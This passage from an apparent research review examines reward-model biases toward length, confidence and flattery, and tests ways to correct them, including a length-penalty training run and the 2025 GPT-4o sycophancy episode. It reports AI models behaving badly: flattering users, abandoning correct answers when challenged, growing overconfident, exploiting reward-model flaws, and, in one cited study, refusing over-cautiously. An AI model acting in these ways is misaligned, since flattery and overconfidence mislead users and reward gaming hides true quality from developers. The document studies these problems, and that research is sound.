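| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, has the usual bias toward long answers. It could not distinguish correct from incorrect answers of similar length, and its 83.7% on padded answers came entirely from their length. The developers of the four newer models curated the training data to remove this preference, and these models now give correct answers lower scores for being wordy. Projection closed most of the gap in three of the four, but its effect on Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant.

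Projection also reduced two other biases. Before projection, adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 points. Afterwards, each model either lost less than two points or gained accuracy. Projection was less reliable at reducing the tendency to favour an option because of its place in a list. In DeBERTa, the standard deviation of accuracy across four positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points on maths questions, but in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B it fell only from 17.2 to 16.0. Projection using a single direction was not effective against biases toward agreeing with the user or toward the style of particular language models.

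Fein and colleagues separately tested how much of the information about length lay along one direction. In AllenAI-Llama-8B, a linear classifier separated padded from concise answers almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.996. When they removed one direction and retrained the classifier, its AUROC fell to 0.509, about chance. In Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, the AUROC fell only from 1.000 to 0.770, so that model evidently stores length along several directions.

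Removing the length direction lowered average accuracy only slightly on RewardBench 2, a broader benchmark, from 70.1% to 69.3%. On the same benchmark, the correlation between DeBERTa's scores and length dropped from 0.61 to 0.07. AllenAI-Llama-8B's correlation rose from 0.37 to 0.44, although this model had been giving lower scores to wordy answers to maths problems. An auditor who looked only at the overall correlation would have concluded that AllenAI-Llama-8B favoured long answers and that removing the length direction had strengthened this preference.

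### Neurons, sparse features and rewritten answers

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) intervene on individual neurons, the single numbers that a network computes on the way to its score. Using 500 examples, they find the neurons whose values correlate most strongly with length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text or words copied from the prompt. They fix each of these neurons at its median value for every answer, so its value no longer varies with length. They fix about 1.7% of the neurons in the reward model GRM and under 0.1% in another, FsfairX.

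The comparison between the method and calibration used RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can ignore presentation. The correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the incorrect one in the easy pairs, and shorter or less heavily formatted in the hard pairs.

| Reward model | Correction | Easy pairs | Normal pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | None | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% |
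| GRM | Calibration | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% |
| GRM | Neurons | 86.2% | 71.9% | 47.6% |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
| FsfairX | Calibration | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% |
| FsfairX | Neurons | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% |

Calibration nearly removed the bias in GRM but reversed it in FsfairX, which now does 20 points better when the correct answer is the plainer one. Shinoda and colleagues correctly emphasise that fixing neurons avoids such trade-offs, but it also leaves most of the original bias in place.

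The policies show the same difference. A Llama 3 policy trained on pairs chosen using FsfairX gave answers averaging 2,368 characters. Calibration shortened them to 1,929 and raised the length-controlled win rate from 37.8% to 43.1%, but the ordinary win rate fell from 49.7% to 47.1%. Fixing neurons instead barely shortened the answers, to an average of 2,345 characters, but raised both win rates by about 1.5 points.

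Lamparth and colleagues describe two further approaches from 2026. Song and colleagues adjust the features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each of a model's internal vectors as a combination of a few features from a large set. Policies improved in every combination of models and data the team tested. Developers using this method don't need to name the biases in advance, but they can correct only those for which the autoencoder happens to learn a feature.

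Kim and colleagues change the data instead, adding counterfactual pairs whose answers differ only in length. Unlike most ordinary comparisons, these pairs separate a preference for length from a preference for content. After this training, the length-controlled win rate of a small policy rose from 19.0% to 37.2%, and its answers became shorter. But their check on the reward model used only pairs in which raters had preferred the shorter answer, so it could not have detected an overcorrection.

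### Choosing the best of 64 answers

Lamparth and colleagues tested calibration and projection on the same five reward models using best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers to a prompt and the reward model selects the highest-scoring one. This substitutes for training a policy and takes less compute. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt. The researchers fitted both corrections on one set of prompts and tested them on another.

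On AlpacaEval, calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when the answers to all prompts were pooled. Best-of-N selection only compares answers to the same prompt, so the researchers also calculated the correlation among the 64 answers to each prompt and averaged the results. The win rates in the table compare the answers chosen after each correction with those chosen by the original reward model, so 50% means no change.

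| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, original | Calibrated | Projected | Win rate, calibrated | Win rate, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

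After calibration, all four of the stronger models tended to give higher scores to shorter answers to the same prompt, and in three of them the correlation between length and score was larger in magnitude than before. An invented example with two prompts shows how a correlation pooled across prompts can miss how length affects scores within a prompt. One prompt asks for a quick fact and the other for an essay. The reward model gives both answers to each prompt the same score, so length doesn't affect which answer wins. But the essays are longer and score higher, so the pooled correlation is 0.89, and the fitted trend rises by one point per 100 words.

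| Prompt | Words | Original score | Trend | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick fact | 100 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Quick fact | 300 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Essay | 500 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Essay | 700 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The calibrated scores have a pooled correlation with length of exactly zero, but calibration has introduced a bias that wasn't there before: the shorter answer to each prompt now scores two points higher. This error is easy to make because the Bradley-Terry formula leaves each prompt's average score arbitrary, and a pooled correlation depends partly on those averages.

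On the maths problems in GSM8K, calibration pushed the scores in the opposite direction, towards longer answers. For the four stronger models, the within-prompt correlations between length and score rose from between −0.024 and +0.030 to between +0.074 and +0.146. This may have happened because harder problems attract longer answers and lower scores. The pooled trend would then slope downwards, and subtracting it would give a bonus to the longer answer to every problem. The share of chosen answers that were correct fell from 62.1% to 61.2% on average, mostly because AllenAI-Llama-8B dropped from 71.5% to 67.9%. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B improved slightly, from 65.8% to 66.2%.

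On AlpacaEval, projection brought the within-prompt correlations closer to zero in all five models, and four of them chose better answers. On GSM8K, it raised average accuracy to 62.8%, but nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. No other model changed by more than 0.2 points.

The within-prompt correlation is a more relevant measure than the pooled one, but it does not reliably predict win rate either. Projection almost eliminated this correlation in AllenAI-Llama-8B, and the model's win rate fell to 46.2%, the lowest in the table. After calibration, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B had the largest correlation in the table, yet its win rate rose to 51.2%. This may be because the corrections also remove information about quality, in amounts that differ between models.

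These losses seem to conflict with the gains that Huang and colleagues reported for trained policies, which also depended on comparing answers to the same prompt. The choice of reward models probably explains much of the difference. Huang and colleagues trained their policies with two reward models that had a strong length bias, so a rough correction still helped. Four of the five reward models in the re-evaluation came from developers who had already tried to reduce the bias, and there was little left to remove between answers to the same prompt.

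The comparison also favours projection in some ways. Three members of the team that devised projection, Fein and colleagues, also co-wrote the re-evaluation, and both papers report the same results, so they count as one piece of evidence. For AlpacaEval, Fein and colleagues derived the direction from the two longest and two shortest answers to each prompt, so it reflected differences between answers to the same prompt. Calibration could do the same if a developer subtracted each prompt's average score and length before fitting the trend. The researchers also used a single calibration setting for all the reward models, as the original paper had done.

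Calibration's win rates are all within two percentage points of 50%, and length control is imperfect. Lamparth and colleagues cite a case in which just telling a model how long its answers should be moved its length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%. They did not measure whether the chosen answers had become more confident or more flattering. Where the answers got worse, the cause could be the loss of useful information about length or a shift to another bias.

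## A length penalty that made a model overconfident

The best-of-64 tests did not show whether correcting for length had made the chosen answers more confident. In a separate experiment, Lamparth and colleagues trained a small chatbot with a penalty on long answers and measured its confidence directly. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but its confidence rose slightly while it got many more answers wrong.

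### Twelve training runs

The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and the reward model was Skywork-Llama-8B from the best-of-64 tests. The researchers subtracted a penalty from every score:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · (number of tokens in y)/100

They trained with λ set to 0, 4 and 8, using four random seeds for each value. Each run lasted 600 steps on a public set of general instructions, with answers capped at 256 tokens.

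The training method was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers, in this case four. GRPO then compares each answer's score with the rest of its group:

advantage of answer i = (r′_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. As *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, subtracting the mean discards the absolute level of the scores, so four poor answers can produce the same advantages as four good ones.

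To measure confidence, the researchers asked each trained model 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA. The model gave one guess per question and the probability that it was right, and another language model marked the guesses. AUROC here measures how reliably correct guesses came with a higher stated confidence than wrong ones. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after sorting the guesses into ten bands by confidence. The researchers also asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the exam benchmark MMLU. To test for sycophancy, they challenged the model's answers to other questions and counted how many correct ones it changed to wrong ones.

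The table gives averages over the four runs, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
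| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 (0.23–0.28) | 0.30 (0.26–0.34) | 0.41 (0.32–0.50) |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
| Correct answers abandoned when challenged | 0.65 | 0.58 (0.52–0.64) | 0.65 (0.59–0.70) | 0.60 (0.54–0.66) |

Reinforcement learning without the penalty did not change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. The changes in confidence, TriviaQA accuracy, AUROC and calibration error were statistically significant at λ = 8 and borderline at λ = 4. MMLU accuracy and sycophancy did not change significantly at either strength. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that sycophancy had little room to rise, because the original model already abandoned 65% of its correct answers.

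Most of the increase in overconfidence comes from lower accuracy. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.24 without a penalty and by 0.43 at λ = 8. The drop in accuracy accounts for 0.15 of that 0.19 increase, and the rise in confidence accounts for 0.04. The small rise still matters because a well-calibrated model would have become much less confident as its accuracy fell. Adding four points to every stated probability would not have changed the AUROC, so the lower AUROC shows that the model also became worse at telling its right guesses from its wrong ones.

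The accuracy interval at λ = 8 is very wide. Each run was tested on 1,000 questions, so random variation in which questions were chosen would change its accuracy by only about three points either way. The four runs must therefore have differed a lot, and one or two bad runs may account for much of the average drop.

The penalty was also large compared with the bias it was meant to correct. Training without it lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, though the 256-token cap may have hidden some of the bias. In the best-of-64 tests, this reward model's scores were only weakly linked to length. With the penalty at 8, answers ended up 22 tokens shorter than before training, so the penalised reward probably favoured short answers instead of being neutral on length.

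### Six outcomes of a correction

The penalty used a fixed coefficient, but in their theory Lamparth and colleagues estimate the coefficient instead. They list the features of interest, φ₁ to φ_K, and regress the learned reward on all of them over the audit distribution, which is the fixed set of examples used to test a correction. The regression gives each feature a weight g, and the correction subtracts the unwanted feature's contribution, r − g · φ. This is a projection, because the corrected reward has a weight of exactly zero on that feature in the audit data, so an auditor who later checks the same data for a length bias will always find none. As with neutralising in insurance, the other listed features keep their own weights and take on none of the deleted one's, because the regression included them all.

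The classification of outcomes compares a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. It depends on whether true quality changed and whether any other spurious feature changed. A feature is spurious if changing it does not affect expected quality when the prompt and the other listed features are held fixed. The names below are plain versions of the paper's labels.

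| True quality | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with side effects |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution (harmful) |

Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking for a single reward, so their test cannot show whether an edit to the reward helped.

A sixth possibility is dependence on the audit set, where the same recipe produces different outcomes depending on the examples used to estimate g. In one of the paper's simulations, the learned reward falls with length among very short answers and rises with length among longer ones. An audit set centred on average answers gives length a weight of +1.0, and correcting for it ends in harmful substitution. An audit set centred on short answers gives a weight of −1.4, so subtracting it adds a bonus for length,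 and the correction ends in success with side effects.

Lamparth and colleagues classify their experiment at λ = 8 as harmful substitution, treating confidence as the other spurious feature and TriviaQA accuracy as true quality. The same runs would count as neutral substitution if MMLU accuracy were the measure of quality.

### How confidence can rise when its weight doesn't

A worked example shows how deleting one weight can change another feature. Suppose the features of the reference policy's answers follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, and the reward is a weighted sum c · φ. The exact solution for a trained policy multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(c · φ/β). Multiplying a normal density by an exponential of this kind shifts its mean and leaves its covariance alone, because

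−½ φᵀΣ⁻¹φ + cᵀφ/β = −½ (φ − Σc/β)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − Σc/β) + constant

so the average features after training are Σc/β.

Suppose β = 1, length and confidence each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is ρ, and the reward has a weight of 1 on length and 0.5 on confidence. After training, average length is 1 + 0.5ρ and average confidence is ρ + 0.5. Deleting the length weight reduces average length to 0.5ρ and average confidence to 0.5.

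| Correlation in the reference policy | Length, before and after the correction | Confidence, before and after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0.7 → −0.3 | −0.1 → 0.5 |
| 0 | 1.0 → 0.0 | 0.5 → 0.5 |
| +0.6 | 1.3 → 0.3 | 1.1 → 0.5 |

The reward's weight on confidence is 0.5 throughout. If long answers tend to be hesitant, the reward for length was lowering confidence, so deleting it raises confidence. If long answers tend to be confident, the reward for length was raising confidence, so deleting it reduces both length and confidence.

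This is the reverse of omitted-variable bias, where a positive correlation with the deleted feature raises the proxy's weight. Here the weights are fixed, and a positive correlation makes the second feature less common after the correction. A developer worried about proxies therefore needs to know whether the corrected reward was refitted, in which case positively correlated features are the danger, or made by subtracting a term, in which case negatively correlated ones are.

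Any change in another spurious feature counts as substitution, whether that feature rises or falls. With a correlation of +0.6, confidence falls from 1.1 to 0.5. A developer would probably welcome that, but if true quality stayed the same, it would still count as substitution in the table of outcomes. The paper's own simulated examples of substitution also have a positive correlation and a second bias that shrinks.

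The formula also casts doubt on whether optimisation pressure moves from one feature to another. A penalty of size λ on length changes average confidence by −ρλ/β, which doesn't depend on the reward's weight on confidence. With a correlation of −0.6 and β = 1, a penalty of 1 raises confidence by 0.6 even if the reward places no value on confidence.

Removing one feature from the reward can also increase the training pressure on another if training rescales the reward. Many implementations divide scores by their standard deviation, as GRPO does within each group. In the row with zero correlation, the reward's standard deviation is √(1² + 0.5²) = 1.12 before the correction and 0.5 after it. Dividing by these figures raises the effective weight on confidence from 0.45 to 1, so average confidence more than doubles even though the two features are uncorrelated. Lamparth and colleagues therefore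 recommend reporting how much a correction changes the spread of the scores.

In the GRPO experiment, rescaling probably had the opposite effect. The reward model had little length bias to cancel, so a large penalty would mostly have increased the spread of rewards within each group. If the penalty varied as much within a group as the reward model's score did, and independently of it, dividing by the standard deviation would cut the weight on that score by 29%.

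### What an audit can and cannot detect

In the worked example, the outcome depended on the correlation between features in the reference policy's answers. An audit set made of other people's or other models' answers may not have the same correlation. The paper's first theorem builds on this difference to prove that any score based only on the audit examples can be identical in four situations that end in success, success with side effects, substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the score uses the examples' features, original and corrected rewards, and true quality.

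The proof constructs the four situations. Each answer has three features: length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality alone, the learned reward is the sum of all three, and the correction deletes length. The features are independent in the audit data. The four situations differ only in how the reference policy correlates length with confidence and with quality. Average features after training are Σc/β, so when β = 1, deleting length subtracts its correlation with confidence from average confidence, and its correlation with quality from average quality.

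| Length and confidence | Length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with side effects |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution (harmful) |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audit data, the rewards and the correction are the same in every row, so anything calculated from them is the same too. More examples of the same kind, or a test for flattery alongside the one for length, would not help. Confidence falls in the two middle rows, but the proof also holds with −0.5 in the first column, and then confidence rises.

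The theorem proves that such cases exist, but not how common they are. Audit scores still carry some information. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise, then optimised a policy against each. The reward models' accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark predicted how well the policies did, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for reinforcement learning.

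The proof also requires the audit examples to differ from the reference policy's own answers. If they are the same and β is known, a developer can estimate what training will do without running it by weighting each answer by exp(r/β). That estimate becomes unreliable when training concentrates on answers the reference policy rarely gives, such as permanently blocking the on-ramp in the traffic simulation.

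Park and colleagues, also cited in the paper, found the gap in real data. They examined models trained by direct preference optimisation, where the policy's own probabilities imply a reward. That implied reward correlated only weakly with length on the preference data used for training, but substantially on answers the trained policy wrote.

The second theorem's remedy is to train one policy on the original reward and another on the corrected one, then measure true quality and every listed spurious feature in the outputs of both policies (the policy-induced distributions). These measurements always identify which of the outcomes has occurred, and the proof is short because these quantities define the outcomes. In practice, nobody can observe true quality directly, so a developer has to use a stand-in such as trivia accuracy. Measurements also vary randomly, so "no change" has to mean "no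 change larger than the margin of error".

The guarantee also covers only the listed features. Lamparth and colleagues concede that a clean result shows no substitution "within the measured panel" and that pressure could have moved to an unmeasured feature. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and testing each correction on at least two reference policies from different model families. Their own GRPO experiment tracks those three features but uses one reference policy.

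### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues then applied this standard to 30 published methods for reducing bias in preference learning. None of the papers reported enough to establish a clean success.

Five showed true quality falling in at least one setting, two of them only in the best-of-64 re-evaluation. One of the other three was a length penalty that Park and colleagues added to direct preference optimisation. In one setting, a judge preferred the model's summaries to the reference summaries about 56% of the time without the penalty and about 45% with it. Park and colleagues called the difference statistically insignificant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is significant.

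Another twelve methods improved the policy's outputs by some measure of quality, but their developers did not check a stated list of other features. For three of the twelve, they tracked the length of the policy's answers, and for one of these they also tracked refusals. For the remaining thirteen methods, the developers did not isolate the correction's effect on a trained policy. Developers did not measure confidence in the policy's outputs for any of the 30 methods, although a length penalty could easily affect it.

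These counts reflect missing evidence, and many of the twelve may well be clean successes. The standard is also demanding because it requires at least two training runs, a measure of quality independent of the reward, and a detector for each listed feature.

### Moved pressure or missing hedges

In Lamparth and colleagues' interpretation, the policy raised its reward through confidence because it could no longer do so through length. Reward models do tend to give higher scores to confident answers, as Fein and colleagues found when they added doubt to correct answers.

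The runs without a penalty are a problem for this account. They used the same reward model, and nothing prevented it from rewarding confidence, yet stated confidence stayed at 0.80. Answers in those runs also grew by only 12 tokens, so there was little pressure toward longer answers for a penalty to redirect.

A simpler explanation is that short answers leave out hedges. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that models write longer answers, with more qualifications, when they are uncertain. That would make the correlation between length and confidence negative, as in the first row of the worked example, and a length penalty would then raise confidence however the reward model scored confidence. Hedges also add length, so at λ = 8 a five-token expression of doubt increases the penalty by 0.4 points.

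The simple explanation has its own difficulty because the confidence test asked for a guess and a number. A model saves few tokens, if any, by writing 0.84 instead of 0.80, so the habit of sounding sure would have had to spread from ordinary answers to stated probabilities. Moved pressure has the same difficulty, because the training prompts were general instructions that did not normally ask for a probability.

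Neither explanation accounts well for the loss of accuracy, which is the larger effect. The penalty may have outweighed the reward for being right. To win, a correct answer that is 100 tokens longer than a wrong one must score more than λ points higher before the penalty. If it scores six points higher, it wins at λ = 4 and loses at λ = 8. *EFRame* (2025) describes a related problem with GRPO when a reward combines accuracy with length. If all the answers in a group are wrong, length alone determines the advantages, and training rewards the shortest wrong answer. The Skywork scores are not binary, but near-ties in quality would have much the same effect. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* proposes rescaling the reward according to length instead of subtracting a fixed penalty. If a wrong answer earns zero reward, it then gains nothing by being short.

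The policy may also have started to exploit other flaws in the reward model. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit by Wang and colleagues, which found that the same reward model gave higher scores for 10 of 17 attributes that an AI judge disliked. These included invented supporting details and a made-up quotation from a named official. A policy that learned to invent details might well do worse at trivia, but nobody counted the invented details in the trained policy's answers.

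The researchers also did not count refusals, and a reply of "I don't know" would presumably have been marked wrong. They think an increase in refusals is unlikely, partly because no rescaling of the confidence figures could explain the drop in accuracy. That argument rules out a change in how the model states its confidence, but not a change in how often it declines to answer. Miao and colleagues had earlier found that policies trained with the same kind of length penalty became prone to over-cautious refusals late in training, which is nearly the opposite of overconfidence.

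Lamparth and colleagues suggest testing their interpretation by regressing reward-model scores on stated confidence, comparing answers to the same prompt and controlling for length. They expect to find that the reward model rewards confidence. But all twelve runs used the same frozen reward model, including the four in which confidence did not rise. The regression could therefore confirm that the model had an incentive to sound confident without showing that this incentive caused the rise in confidence.

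A more direct experiment would prevent the reward model from rewarding confidence. A separate program would strip expressions of doubt and certainty from each answer before it was scored, so the reward model could not tell a hesitant answer from a confident one. The length penalty would still count the tokens in the original answer. Researchers would train with and without the penalty, under both stripped and ordinary scoring. If the penalty raised confidence only under ordinary scoring, the reward model's preference for confident answers would be responsible. If it raised confidence equally under both, the pressure to be short would be enough to explain the increase. Two more runs could also leave hedges out of the token count, to show whether the policy was dropping them just to save tokens.

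The same runs should also record accuracy and refusals, and include penalties well below 4. Results from one small model show that a length penalty can do serious damage while the targeted feature and a standard benchmark both look fine, but not how often this happens or whether a milder penalty would have shortened the answers safely. The twelve runs used one reward model and one set of prompts. The figures for confidence, accuracy and AUROC all come from the same trivia guesses, so they do not independently confirm one another.

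## Removing the reward for flattery

In the twelve training runs, the length penalty did not significantly change how often the model abandoned a correct answer when challenged. Giving in this way is a form of sycophancy, which means pleasing users at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. Other forms include praising poor work and siding with a user who was at fault in a quarrel. Developers have tried to remove the reward for sycophancy with the same tools they use on length. The results are generally worse, partly because the wording of an answer alone does not show whether it is sycophantic.

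### Agreement, praise and taking sides

These behaviours can occur separately. A chatbot can call a question brilliant and then correct the mistake in it, or confirm the mistake without a compliment. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) also separates praise from sympathy, such as "I understand why you feel that way", which accepts an emotion without judging the person who has it.

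Even a single form of flattery can depend on how someone asks. Lamparth and colleagues analysed eight chatbots' responses to posts from r/AITA, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They used only posts where other Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault. Each chatbot wrote a full reply and, in a separate query, gave a verdict for or against the poster. An AI judge found that 38.7% of the replies endorsed the poster, while 44.4% of the verdicts cleared the poster. But a chatbot's reply and verdict agreed in only 72.1% of cases. At those rates, they would agree 51% of the time by chance. A chatbot may therefore side with someone in conversation but rule against them when asked for a verdict.

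A program can measure length from the answer alone, but detecting sycophancy also requires information about what is true. "You're right" is honest if the user is right and may be sycophantic if the user is wrong. All forms of sycophancy win the user's approval, which makes sycophancy closer to an aim than to a feature of the text. It doesn't follow that the model aims to win approval, because raters who share a user's mistake also reward agreement with it.

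Praise shows how much context a detector needs. Vennemeyer and colleagues score the amount of praise in an answer, P, and subtract the amount W that the situation warrants:

excess = max(0, P − W), where W = α · σ(b + c · (V − E))

V is the quality of the user's contribution and E is the ability expected of that user, both between 0 and 1. The researchers estimate α, b and c from labelled examples. A five-year-old and an engineer who solve the same easy sum have the same V, but the engineer has a higher E and so warrants less praise. On new answers, this measure separated excessive from warranted praise with an AUROC of 0.919, compared with 0.700 for GPT-5.4 as a judge. The measure partly reflects the researchers' own judgment of how much praise is warranted, because they fitted the formula to their own labels. Two experienced schoolteachers only moderately agreed with those labels (a Cohen's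 kappa of 0.45 on average, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to limit the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

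OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed the model's use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

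Diluting one signal with another can be enough to reverse the direction of training. Suppose flattery has a covariance of −0.2 with the primary signal and +0.5 with the thumbs ratings. If the ratings receive a share w of the total weight, the covariance of flattery with the combined reward is

−0.2 × (1 − w) + 0.5 × w

which becomes positive once w exceeds 2/7, or about 29%. Below that share, light training makes flattery rarer, and above it training makes flattery more common, although neither signal has changed. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's accounts do not give the real weights.

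OpenAI's checks before release did not include a test for sycophancy. Its other automated tests generally looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. OpenAI usually judges such trials partly by users' thumbs ratings, which the update had also added to the reward, so the trial was unlikely to reveal a fault in those ratings. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the trial users liked it.

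The rollback replaced the whole model, so it doesn't show what would have happened if OpenAI had removed only the thumbs signal. Neither account gives a rate of sycophancy before, during or after the update.

Vennemeyer and colleagues later tested newer models and found excessive praise in 15.1% of answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 12.0% from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, 29.0% from Qwen3 30B and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The rates depended heavily on the subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised users excessively in 0.3% of its answers on chemistry and 41.9% on moral reasoning, where GPT-5.4 reached 53.9%. Excessive praise was still common a year after the rollback, at least on questions without an answer key, but these figures cannot show whether it had become rarer.

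### A penalty from a sycophancy detector

Before the GPT-4o episode, Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, tried to correct a reward model directly. They trained a linear classifier, or probe, to recognise sycophantic answers from the reward model's internal vectors, then subtracted a multiple of the probe's score from the reward, as a length penalty subtracts a multiple of the word count. They chose the multiple so that the penalty varied about three-quarters as much as the original reward among 32 answers to the same request.

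To test the correction, Papadatos and Freedman had a chatbot give feedback on 300 poems. The user said they liked the poem, said they disliked it, or gave no opinion, and GPT-4 judged which feedback was the most positive. The researchers calculated how often feedback was more positive when the user liked the poem than when the user gave no opinion, and subtracted the same figure for when the user disliked it. The difference is near zero for a chatbot that ignores the user's opinion and 100 percentage points for one that always follows it. As N increased, this difference grew when the original reward model selected the best of N answers, but shrank when the penalty was added.

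The result covers only one form of sycophancy, in which feedback follows the user's taste. A reward that pushed all feedback towards the same lukewarm tone would also reduce the difference. Papadatos and Freedman left the effect on general performance to later work. They also describe an earlier attempt by Wei and colleagues, who fine-tuned several models to ignore the user's opinion on survey questions about language research. Sycophancy fell by an average of 20% on such questions, but the improvement did not carry over to questions about politics and philosophy.

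### Harmful and helpful agreement

Fein and colleagues tried to project agreement out of five reward models, as they had done with length. They added a suggested answer to each question and compared the models' internal vectors for replies that accepted the suggestion with those for replies that rejected it. Ideally, removing the average difference between the two sets of vectors would stop a reward model from favouring wrong suggestions while leaving it able to benefit from right ones.

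The table averages their results over four sets of questions. The middle column covers questions the reward model got right without a suggestion, and the last column covers those it got wrong.

| Reward model | Accepts a wrong suggestion, before → after | Accepts a right suggestion, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67.3% → 64.4% | 43.5% → 29.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 45.6% → 34.8% | 47.3% → 25.6% |
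| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.8% → 18.3% | 43.6% → 25.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 51.9% → 50.1% | 81.8% → 28.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29.3% → 24.5% | 39.2% → 26.5% |

Removing a single direction reduced harmful agreement in 17 of the 20 combinations of reward model and question set, but every model lost at least twice as many points of helpful agreement as of harmful agreement. The direction represented agreement in general, so removing it did not cleanly remove sycophancy. When Fein and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell harmful from helpful agreement, the AUROC ranged from 0.49, about chance, to 0.77. The same kind of classifier had reached almost 1 for length in some models.

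Their evidence on the style of particular language models is less direct. They measured how typical each answer was of one language model compared with nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, though one reached 0.37. Linear classifiers could partly recognise style, with AUROCs from 0.66 to 0.85, and removing one direction did not consistently make style harder to recognise. This suggests information about style lies along several directions, but these results don't measure how much a reward model would still favour a style after the projection.

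### Suppressing one kind and keeping the others

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots instead of reward models and found a much cleaner separation. Their main tests used sums and simple facts that a model reliably got right when nobody suggested an answer. They computed one direction for agreeing with false claims, one for agreeing with true claims and one for praise. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the two agreement directions were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). By layer 25, the similarity had dropped to 0.07. The praise direction stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout the network.

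Adding a multiple of one direction to a model's internal vectors mainly changed the behaviour associated with that direction. In Qwen3-30B, the direction for false agreement changed false agreement by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, while the largest change in another behaviour averaged 1.0 point. The effect was less specific in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, where the praise direction changed praise by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9. The researchers measured praise in these tests by having the model complete a sentence that began "you are", which is unlike a normal conversation.

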